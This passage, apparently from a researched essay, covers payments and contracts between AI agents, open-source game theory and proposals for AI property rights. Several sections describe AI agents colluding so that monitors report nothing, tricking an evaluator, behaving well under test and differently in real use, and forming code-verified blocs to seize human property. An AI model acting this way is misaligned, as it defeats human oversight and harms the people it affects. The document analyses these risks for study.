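Long contracts also allow what economists call hold-up. Suppose the programming agent spends 300 tokens adapting its software to one host's unusual chips, and the new version is useless anywhere else. The host can then raise its price by almost 300 tokens, because paying that is still cheaper for the agent than adapting its software again for another host. An agent that foresees this won't adapt its software, even if doing so would have benefited both sides.

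In an old American case, a salmon company hired fishermen in San Francisco for 50 dollars a season plus two cents a fish. When they reached Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than 100 dollars plus two cents a fish, and the company agreed. The trial court upheld the new deal, but the appeals court refused to enforce it. The fishermen may have been exploiting the company's position or responding to bad nets, and later research has not fully settled which. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) uses the case to show that courts often can't tell extortion from a fair response to changed circumstances.

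Economists have designed contracts that limit hold-up without banning renegotiation. Holden and Malani use the example of Corning, which makes glass for Apple's phones. Corning gets the right to a default sale on fixed terms. Apple may propose new terms only once, so that it can offer a better deal if circumstances change, but Corning can always insist on the default sale. The contract needs a large penalty to deter Apple from refusing the default sale or making a second offer. But courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual damage, and the two companies may agree to cancel a penalty when it falls due.

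Holden and Malani therefore want a smart contract to collect the penalty and give it to strangers. The contract would send Apple's money to randomly generated addresses and publish the private keys to those addresses, so that anyone could take the money. If a court ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the contract would raise the penalty by the same amount.

The contract has to detect a second offer, so it needs access to both companies' messages and accounts, and it still can't hear two employees talking in a corridor. Holden and Malani acknowledge this limit. The method may suit AI agents better, because they usually communicate in writing, although an agent could use a channel that the contract doesn't know about. Holden and Malani also assume that a court can't undo the payment without controlling most of the blockchain's computing power or tokens. On Arbitrum, nine council members could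 do it. (Both economists had consulted for a blockchain startup, which they disclose and consider irrelevant to their argument.)

A more serious objection is that no one can foresee everything. Holden and Malani describe a supplier that must deliver a part on Friday or pay 150 dollars. On Tuesday a hurricane destroys its factory. A court might excuse the supplier, but a smart contract would take the 150 dollars. They see this predictability as an advantage, because the two sides can test the code under many conditions before they sign. But the two sides can test only the conditions they think of, and economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some conditions out.

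Holden and Malani accept that two parties should ban renegotiation completely only if they expect hold-up to harm them more than inflexibility. In a one-week programming job, hold-up is often the greater harm. Over twenty years, a rigid contract becomes much riskier, because the host's chips may go out of production and the stablecoin's issuer may close. If both sides can amend the contract by agreement, hold-up becomes possible again, and if an arbitrator can amend it, either side could try to bribe the arbitrator.

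### How much AI agents trade today

Most payments between programs currently use no escrow. They go through x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare for buying things like web searches and data. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment. A go-between checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain. The buyer has no guarantee of getting what it paid for, but it risks very little. Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, charges one cent per query, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*.

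x402 has processed many payments but relatively little money. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, reports a Chainalysis count of about 138.5 million payments on the Base blockchain alone by the end of September 2026. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study for TRM Labs, finds that about 52.7 million dollars had moved through x402 on three blockchains since May 2025. After removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with 25.6 million dollars.

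Even the remaining payments didn't come mainly from AI agents, as far as Hodge could tell. An ordinary script leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent, so he looked for small payments of varying amounts, which suggest a buyer choosing among services. A stricter test also required activity over several months and either registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge admits he may have missed agents that always pay the same price to one service.

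Other estimates suggest that about half or more of the activity isn't real trade. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the analytics firm Artemis classed an average of 64 per cent of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis doesn't publish its full method, because projects could use it to avoid detection. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, which also uses Artemis data, adds that about 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90 per cent of the remaining spending. Monthly volume fell from 5.15 million dollars in November 2025 to 1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

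Hodge also found that 99.6 per cent of the money was in USDC, so Circle could block almost any agent that earns income this way.

Larger trades require more trust. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains how three standards are meant to work together. ERC-8004 gives agents an identity and a public record of reviews, and ERC-8183 and x402 handle their payments. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and counted more than 170,000 registered agents. Only about 12,000 of them (3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base) had a valid registration file and a working service.

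The reviews are currently of little use. An agent's owner can't review it from the same address but can easily use another, and posting a review typically costs between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated fakes. On Base, removing their reviews left 87 per cent of the rated agents with no valid review. An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat could buy one with a good record.

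The third part of ERC-8004, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not been deployed on any of the three blockchains by then. ERC-8183 is still a draft, and there seems to be no public count of the money its escrows have handled.

### What a deposit covers

Escrow works well for a one-week, 100-token job, as long as the contract's code has no serious fault and someone can judge the result. The customer can't take back the tokens on its own while the programming agent works, and the programming agent can't collect them without delivering something. This protection covers only the money in the contract.

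Suppose the customer also gives the programming agent access to sales records that a competitor would buy for 10,000 tokens. A deposit of 50 tokens won't stop the agent from selling the records. An agent that sells data faces a similar risk, because once the buyer has the file, no contract can stop the buyer from copying it. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a system in which AI agents license data to each other through tokens. Its example licence still has fields for a jurisdiction, a way to resolve disputes, and enforcement outside the blockchain.

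An agent might want to protect its savings by making its host put down a deposit, which a contract would destroy if the host stole the savings. If the agent has 100,000 tokens, the deposit would have to be at least that large. At 5 per cent interest, the host would want at least 5,000 tokens a year for locking up the deposit, which is everything the agent could earn on its savings at that rate. The contract also couldn't detect the theft, because a payment that the host signs with a copy of the agent's key looks exactly like one that the agent signed.

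## Agents that can read each other's code

A deposit deters theft only if a contract can detect the theft and the thief has enough to lose. AI agents may have another option, because software determines what they do and other software can read it. If each of two agents could check that the other's code won't take its tokens, they might do business safely without a court or a deposit. Game theorists have worked on this idea since the 1980s, mostly with programs a few lines long.

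### The respect-or-seize game

Suppose two agents store each other's backups, so each could copy the other's key and empty its address. Each can respect the other's holdings or seize them. If both respect them, each ends up with 3. When one agent seizes, the victim loses 3 but the thief gains only 1, because it spends most of what it took on hiding where the money came from. The table lists the first agent's result first.

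| | Second agent respects | Second agent seizes |
|---|---|---|
| First agent respects | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent seizes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 1 more by seizing than by respecting, whatever the other agent does. So both seize and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both respected. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each agent submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program reads the other's source code, then decides whether to respect or seize. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised the concept in 2004. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces it to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. The economist Preston McAfee had described the same idea in 1984.

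### Respecting only exact copies

The early papers all found the same solution. Both agents submit the same program, which respects if the other program is identical to it and seizes otherwise. The two programs match, so both respect and each agent gets 3. An agent that submits a different program faces one that seizes, and can then get at most 1. Neither agent gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

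The rule fails when the programs differ only trivially. In Filan's *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives two examples. One programmer might type an extra space, or might write "if the programs differ, seize; otherwise respect", which means the same thing. Either way the texts don't match, so two agents that were both ready to respect each other seize instead.

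The rule could still protect copies of one agent from each other. The copies would have to limit the comparison to the part of their code that makes this decision, since each copy soon has its own memories and perhaps its own key. But if one copy installed an update to that part a day before the others, the others would start robbing it, and it would start robbing them.

Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls that many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

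### Proving that the other will respect

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a program that judges the other program by what it will do instead of by its text. This "suspicious program" searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will respect it. It respects if it finds one and seizes if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never respects an agent that seizes, and it never ends up with 0.

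When two suspicious programs meet, both respect, even though the reasoning this requires seems circular. To prove that the second will respect, the first has to prove that the second finds a proof about the first, which depends on whether the first finds a proof about the second, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this case to about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95 per cent expected the search to run out and both programs to seize.

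The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" for a particular statement. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. A consistent proof system therefore can't prove such an if-then claim for every statement, only for those it can prove anyway.

Each program respects once it finds a proof of the statement "both programs will respect". Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore see that a proof of this statement would make it true. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so a proof exists, and both programs find it and respect.

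Löb's argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will respect." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs can then combine the sentence with the fact that it has a proof to prove that both will respect. When they find this second proof, they respect. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs will respect. This is the sentence itself, so the reasoning has proved it, and both programs will therefore respect.

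A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, so Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for programs that give up after a fixed number of characters. It works if the limit is high enough. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the programs could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022, it was an open problem how much the two programs could differ and still recognise each other quickly with this shortcut.

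### Rules that look friendly

A trusting program respects the other agent's property unless it finds a proof that the other program will seize. It never seizes from an agent that respects its property, yet Critch and colleagues prove that two trusting programs seize from each other. A proof of "both programs will seize" would make both seize, so this statement also meets Löb's condition, and both programs find the proof. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt the suspicious rule first.

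The trusting program also has to search thoroughly. If it checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it respects a program that always seizes, because no proof of the danger is that short.

Critch and colleagues could only guess what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a short answer for the proof system it uses. Swapping the words "respect" and "seize" throughout the suspicious program turns it into the trusting one, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. Because the suspicious program is never robbed, it must be the one that seizes, while the trusting program respects and gets 0.

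A third rule looks like self-defence. A program following it seizes if it can prove "if I respect, the other will seize", and otherwise respects. Critch and colleagues pose its encounter with a program that always respects as an easy exercise, and give mutual respect as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the defensive program will seize would show that "I respect" is false, and would therefore prove "if I respect, the other will seize", which would make the program seize. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the defensive program seizes from a program that always respects.

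If specialists can get a five-line program wrong, an agent's developer can too. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check all their results. AI models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof, and separate software verified every step.

### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that does not use proofs. With a small probability, ε, it respects immediately. Otherwise it gives its own code to a simulation of the other program and copies the simulation's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

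If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other forever. With a positive ε, one of the simulations eventually respects without running another simulation. Each program above it copies that choice, so both agents respect and get 3.

A very generous program would invite theft. In this game, an agent's result is

3 + (its own chance of seizing) − 3 × (the other's chance of seizing).

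Suppose your opponent uses the simulating program, and you submit a program that seizes from it with probability *s*. Your opponent simulates you with probability 1 − ε and then copies what it sees, so it seizes from you with probability (1 − ε)*s*. Your result is

3 + *s* − 3(1 − ε)*s* = 3 − (2 − 3ε)*s*.

If ε is below two thirds, the number in brackets is positive, so any seizing lowers your result and your best choice is to respect. Seizing gains you nothing at exactly two thirds and raises your result above that.

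A program that always seizes gets 1 + 3ε. With ε at 5 per cent, it gets 1.15, which is a strong deterrent, but two simulating programs need a chain of 19 simulations on average. With ε at 50 per cent, they need only one on average, but a program that always seizes gets 2.5. The extra simulations take almost no computing power for short programs, but each one could take a lot for large AI models.

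The method can fail when more than two agents meet. If three agents each simulate the other two, every simulation starts up to two more, and for ε below one half the number can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing each other's text can.

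*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that, given suitable settings, the suspicious program, two related programs that use proofs, and the simulating program all respect one another's property. But they all seize from the program that respects only exact copies of itself, and it seizes from them.

### Unfair bargains and defenceless owners

Readable code can also sustain an unfair arrangement. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' independent choices can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, an agent can always secure a payoff of 1 by seizing.

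Suppose the first agent always respects the second's property, while the second seizes the first's 60 per cent of the time. The first gets 3 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average, and the second gets 3.6. Each program checks that the other is the agreed one and seizes if it isn't. The first agent would get at most 1 by refusing this arrangement, so it does better to accept it, even though its losses amount to tribute. Two programs that always seize are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes mutual respect possible but doesn't guarantee it.

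An owner who never retaliates may get no protection. Barasz and colleagues also designed a program, PrudentBot, that respects another program only if it can prove both that the other will respect it and that the other would seize from a program that always seizes. Two PrudentBots respect each other, but a PrudentBot seizes from any program that respects everybody. Critch and colleagues suggest that programs like PrudentBot could drive those that respect everybody out of a population, which would also make it harder for thieves to survive there. This would not help an owner who has no means of taking anything back.

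Retaliation also fails when one owner has much more than the other. Suppose one agent has 800 tokens, another has 90, and a thief again keeps a third of what it takes. If both seize, the poorer agent loses its 90 tokens and gains about 267. It prefers this to mutual respect, so by the folk theorem no pair of programs can make it respect the richer agent's property every time. The richer agent would need other protection, such as a deposit from the poorer one or future business that a theft would end.

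The agent's host, developer and government are even harder to deter. An agent usually can't take anything they would miss, so they have no reason to join an arrangement in which both sides refrain from taking from each other. Reading each other's code therefore protects agents mainly from other agents.

### How much an agent has to see

Real agents often know only a little about each other. One may know which company trained another, or may only be able to message it and see the replies. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight short programs. Each payoff in their model is 1 lower than in the table above, which doesn't change the incentives.

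In the model, a program gets a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, rather than the other program's code. Transparency measures how far these probabilities narrow down which program it is facing, from 0 per cent (no information) to 100 per cent (certainty). A program respects the other if the probability of facing one it is written to respect reaches a threshold, called its level of caution.

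Duclaux and colleagues then let the more successful programs spread through simulated populations. With caution at 80 per cent, mutual seizure was the only possible outcome at 47 per cent transparency. At 48 per cent, mutual respect became possible, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 50 per cent, mutual respect needed only 14 per cent transparency when the information was about the program's behaviour, and 7 per cent when it was about the text of its code. If programs required complete certainty, mutual respect was possible only with full transparency.

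The exact percentages depend on the choice of the eight programs. The results for a few pairings also depend on assuming one answer to an unsolved question about the length of mathematical proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to respect, but there is no single threshold.

A more general result in the same paper doesn't depend on the choice of programs. Suppose each agent could change what it does in the actual encounter without changing anything the other can observe. Then, if neither randomises over programs, information about the programs doesn't help, and the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in respect-or-seize both seize. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because the agent can behave well on every test and differently when it can tell that it isn't being tested.

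### Language models as readers

Mathematical proofs are hard to find for complicated programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes instead that a language model read another agent's code and estimate what the agent will do. An estimate is less certain than a proof, so it matters how often the model is wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name with random characters. Models did worse on programs that use chance,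 a group that includes Oesterheld's simulating program.

A reader with this accuracy could keep other agents honest in respect-or-seize. Suppose it respects honest agents with probability *a* and mistakenly respects thieves with probability *b*. An honest agent then gets 3*a* on average and a thief gets 1 + 3*b*, so an honest agent does better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/3. If the reader makes each kind of mistake 12 per cent of the time, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.12, a difference of 0.76.

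But honest agents would still suffer from the mistakes. An honest agent that met ten such readers, each with an independent 12 per cent chance of mistaking it for a thief, would have a 72 per cent chance of losing its holdings at least once. Today's models would probably do better than those of 2025, but nobody had written these programs to mislead the reader.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs and play against each other. Before rewriting its program, each agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead, but it didn't raise their scores much above their opponents'.

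In simulated evolution based on these scores, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could form a stable population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. So honest agents may be able to survive among deceptive ones, but only in some settings.

It is also weaker evidence about reading code than it first appears. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on versions of tit for tat, which relies on past moves and needs no access to code. Tit for tat wouldn't protect an agent that could be robbed of everything in one encounter, because the agent would have no second round in which to retaliate.

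### From a program to an agent

In the podcast, Oesterheld's example of a practical use is a charity that lets an AI system manage its donations and publishes the system's source code. Another charity could read the code and donate on the condition that the first one does too. This works if the published program actually makes the decision, and both charities have reason to make sure it does.

A thief could publish one program and run another. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program is running, is meant to prevent this, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key. On Ethereum, contracts can inspect each other's code directly. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives this as a reason program equilibrium is becoming more relevant. The code a contract inspects is the code that validators run. But if the inspected contract is a proxy, whoever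 has the upgrade key can replace its rules after the other side has read them.

The theory assumes that each side submits one program and can't change it afterwards. But an agent that holds savings for decades will go through many versions, and so will every agent that could rob it. Reading another agent's current code doesn't show what that agent will do after an update. The agents could promise to let each other read each new version before it takes effect, but they would have to enforce that promise too, and a developer who wanted to break it could install the update anyway.

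Large neural networks are much harder to read than the programs in the theorems. A network's code mostly describes how to multiply billions of numbers, and its behavior depends on those numbers. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. A suspicious program, which respects only agents whose good conduct it can verify, would then have to treat an honest neural network as a thief.

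Simulation doesn't require a proof, but it does require a copy of the agent and a situation that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. The code of Cooper and colleagues' programs gives them no way to detect a simulation, but a capable AI system might notice that the date is wrong or that no payment ever reaches the blockchain. It could then respect other agents' property during the simulation but still seize it in the real interaction.

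It is dangerous for an agent to hand over a copy of its code, because the reader can then rehearse attacks on the copy in private, as the agent's operator can. Partial disclosure might help. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs that reveal private information only if the other player's program meets conditions they set. But an agent would still have to reveal enough for others to predict what it does with money, and a thief would want the same information.

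An agent could keep its neural network private and let a short, readable program decide whether to respect or seize another agent's property. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see readability as an advantage of having language models write programs, since people and software can inspect those programs more easily than a network. But a readable program binds the agent only if the agent has no other way to act. The neural network could leave the program untouched and use a second account to send the other agent a fraudulent invoice, or the principal could run a second agent that steals the key.

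If a contract controlled every way to take the tokens, it could refuse unauthorised withdrawals, and nobody would need to read anyone's intentions. Mutual reading is most useful where agents could take assets by other means. In those cases, an agent would have to examine everything the other agent and its principal can do.

### Threats that carry themselves out

The power to commit also helps extortionists. In the storage contract described earlier, the client's threat to withhold approval unless it received 80 tokens was hard to believe, because staying silent would cost the client money too. But the client could show the agent a program that approves the file if 80 tokens arrive and otherwise stays silent forever. If the agent can verify that the client can't change the program, the agent does better to pay, because it then loses 40 tokens instead of 110.

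The agent can defend itself by committing first. If its program never pays for approval, and the client reads that program before committing to its own, the threat would only cost the client money. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side knows. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, which some researchers call a commitment race. If both commit without reading the other's program, the agent refuses to pay, the client never responds, and each loses what it would have earned from an ordinary sale.

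It is hard to write a program that refuses all threats, because the program has to recognise a threat. "Pay me 80 tokens or I won't approve your work" may be extortion, or it may come from a client who wants compensation for a damaged file. A program that rejects both will refuse some fair claims, while one that accepts fair claims gives extortionists a reason to disguise their demands as such claims.

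The long-term saver is an attractive target for extortion because it has a lot to lose. If its code is readable, an extortionist can also work out in advance the highest demand it will accept, which they might otherwise have to guess.

### Agents that combine against outsiders

Duclaux and colleagues study mutual respect mainly because they want to prevent it in some settings. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another and report misconduct. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate, which Duclaux and colleagues call collusion, the humans learn nothing. In their model, the information that lets programs respect each other also lets them collude.

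They cite as motivation the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reports described agents working together to trick an evaluator, and some ending their own runs to get information for others. This is evidence that AI agents can cooperate to their own disadvantage, though it doesn't show that they did so by reading each other's code.

Agents could also combine to take property by all following the rule "respect every owner whose code I can verify, and seize from everyone else". They would be safe from each other, and none would gain by switching to a rule that provokes the rest. People have no source code to show, so all human property would be a target. The property of an older agent that nobody can verify would be a target too, even if that agent had never taken anything.

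On a blockchain governed by votes, such a group could take an outsider's tokens by passing a proposal, without stealing any keys. Copies of one model may already vote alike without an agreement. With readable code, agents built on different models could commit to vote as a bloc, and each could check that the others will do so before the proposal comes up. A human minority would see the votes only when the agents cast them.

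Making the code public would help a little. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams could inspect the same programs the agents exchange, and a plainly written rule that singles out humans would be easy to spot. But the agents would have good reason to disguise such a rule. They could demand a feature that only software has, such as an attestation from a particular chip, and describe it as a security requirement, which it might also be.

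Developers can also limit what agents learn about each other, and Duclaux and colleagues expect such limits to matter for controlling AI systems. In their model with caution at 80 per cent, a developer who kept transparency at 47 per cent would prevent all collusion but would also stop the agents from respecting each other's holdings.

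## Legal rights and human promises compared with code

People can't read each other's source code, so they rely on courts and promises when they do business with strangers. AI agents have no standing in court today. Some lawyers and philosophers want to give them standing, and others have worked out how people or companies could hold property on an agent's behalf. These designs protect the agent from some of the parties that a key can't stop, but each makes the agent depend on somebody else.

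### Trade instead of attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that capable AI systems should have three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them or their property. The purpose of these rights is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system is conscious.

They imagine an AI system whose goals partly conflict with its owner's, and which is strong enough to make a fight risky for both sides. The owner would prefer to replace or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals. They model all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each player can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to permanently end the other's ability to pursue its goals. The table gives the humans' result first.

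| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

As in the respect-or-seize game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Fines and other punishments can't deter an AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are right. Suppose humans exploit an AI system less harshly because of this right, so that it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. It prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. Now suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obeying better than fighting, humans would have to give up more than 1,000, leaving them less than 2,999. They would then rather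 leave the AI system alone, in which case it would gain by attacking.

Contracts work differently because both sides gain from a trade. Humans might offer computing time for a vaccine formula, and a court would make both sides deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. Attacking could gain a side 5,000, but it would end all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

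Interest can change the result of this calculation, though Salib and Goldstein leave it out and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. A payment of 3 per round forever is worth more than 5,000 today only if the interest rate is below about 0.06 per cent per round. At 5 per cent a year, one trade a day is worth about 22,400, but one trade a week is worth only about 3,200, even if the trades continue forever. The payoffs are only illustrative, so larger trades could restore the result. But an AI system that cares little about the distant future, or expects its developer to replace it soon, has much less reason to keep the peace.

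Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do the work better. But if it is short of electricity, which people also need, it may do better to take the electricity and do the work itself.

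Even with good contracts, each side has to expect the other to be peaceful. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice unless the other side's chance of attacking is above 83 per cent. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10 per cent chance makes attacking better. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans would then be giving up the chance to exploit them, which would make the offer more believable.

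### Whether humans would keep their word

Humans write the laws and could take back any legal rights they grant AI systems. If AI systems became rich, a government could tax away everything they own without fighting them.

Salib and Goldstein answer that this would destroy the trade that made the rights worth granting. Foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants generally can't vote in American elections, yet the government doesn't tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

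One of their footnotes describes a less comforting case, in which the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent and used it to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison. Confiscation hurt the country as a whole, but the Inquisition kept the money. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom they quote, writes that the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

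The model also leaves out savings, so the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. But if AI systems saved half of what they earned, they would have another 15,000 after 10,000 trades. Humans would then be tempted to confiscate it unless they expected future trade to be worth even more.

Some supporters of AI rights reply that blockchains make confiscation harder. Suppose AI systems have saved 15,000 and future trade with them is worth 10,000 to humans. A government that can take all the savings gains more than the 10,000 it loses in trade, so confiscation is profitable. If it can reach only 40 per cent of the savings, it gets 6,000 and still loses 10,000. Code could therefore make a legal promise more believable without protecting every token. The share a government cannot reach depends heavily on the asset and is usually larger for ether than for stablecoins.

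Human safety is a reason not to make AI rights fully secure. To readers who fear granting rights too soon, Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs tried to seize power, people would unite against them, and the AIs' rights probably wouldn't prevent this. That safeguard is sensible, but it means an AI system that has done nothing wrong could lose its rights because humans feel threatened.

### A shared interest in property

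In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs that own property would respect human property even if people had nothing to sell and lived entirely off rents and shares, because taking it would make every owner's property less secure.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, worth roughly 1 trillion dollars, and divide it among themselves. They could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. He gives the example of Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. He says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

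The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could distinguish owners who still produce something from those who don't, and then rob humans without frightening each other. Assadi replies that AIs that are productive today will later become obsolete. An older AI with savings would then be in the same position as the humans, so it would not want others to get used to robbing owners who no longer work.

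This reply depends on AI progress continuing and on old AIs caring about what happens to their savings. It also requires that AIs can't easily combine against everyone else. Assadi doubts that reading each other's code would let them do so, because neural networks are so hard to understand. And he expects AI to join the economy gradually. He gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance to an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software. If one system quickly became stronger than everyone else combined, it would have no other owners to reassure. (Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing.)

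His argument explains why AIs might respect human property, but it explains less well why humans would respect AI property. An Alaskan and a Texan are both American citizens, but no human will become an AI. Owners can feel safe even when the law denies a whole group the same protection. Before the reforms of 1870 and 1882, English law gave a husband most of his wife's personal property, and this didn't make husbands worry about their own.

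Seizing AI agents' property would hurt humans only if that property were financially tied to their own. If banks lent to agents and pension funds bought the agents' bonds, a government that seized the agents' assets would also hurt savers. Even then, the government might take the savings of a single unpopular agent that had no debts.

Assadi also thinks a right to wages would benefit humans by giving companies an incentive to build safer AIs. If AIs could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to pay it back, so it would have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that want to. But the developer would still be shaping what the agent wants, and an agent trained to hand over its income might never have any savings to protect.

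### People who promise to pay

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, assumes that AI systems won't get legal rights soon and relies instead on the rights people already have. Suppose an AI company offers a model 1 million dollars to do safe and useful work until 2028. Courts wouldn't enforce a contract with the model, so the company signs separate contracts with ten people the model trusts.

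Each person agrees to publicly recommend that AIs work for the company. In return, the company owes that person 100,000 dollars if the model behaved as agreed and wants to spend the money in an acceptable way. Each person also promises the model to spend the money as it asks. If the company refuses to pay, the ten people can sue, and they promise to spend any settlement in the same way. Nobody can enforce these promises to the model.

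If each person is 80 per cent likely to keep their promise, the model would receive 800,000 dollars on average. The chance of it getting nothing is 20 per cent with one person, but about one in ten million with ten who decide independently. A law against such payments could stop all the payments at once, which is one reason Nardo suggests choosing people from several countries.

One comment on the proposal predicts that most of the credibility will come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and little from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. Other comments point out that the company controls what the model sees and could invent the contracts, a problem that neither law nor code can easily solve. A live video call with one of the ten would be harder to fake than an email, but letting the model check for itself gives it freer access to the outside world, where people can monitor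 it less well. Locking the million dollars in a public smart contract doesn't help if the company can show the model a fake blockchain.

Choosing a payment date is also difficult. One commenter would pay only when people can reliably detect dangerous AI systems, which could be many years away. Until then, the ten people would have to stay alive, honest and willing to pay. Another suggests building trust with small payments first, such as donating 100 dollars to a charity at a model's request. Critics object that the scheme would leave prominent researchers feeling obliged to an AI system, and that a manipulative system could use such deals to influence them or make its threats more believable.

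### Companies run by AI

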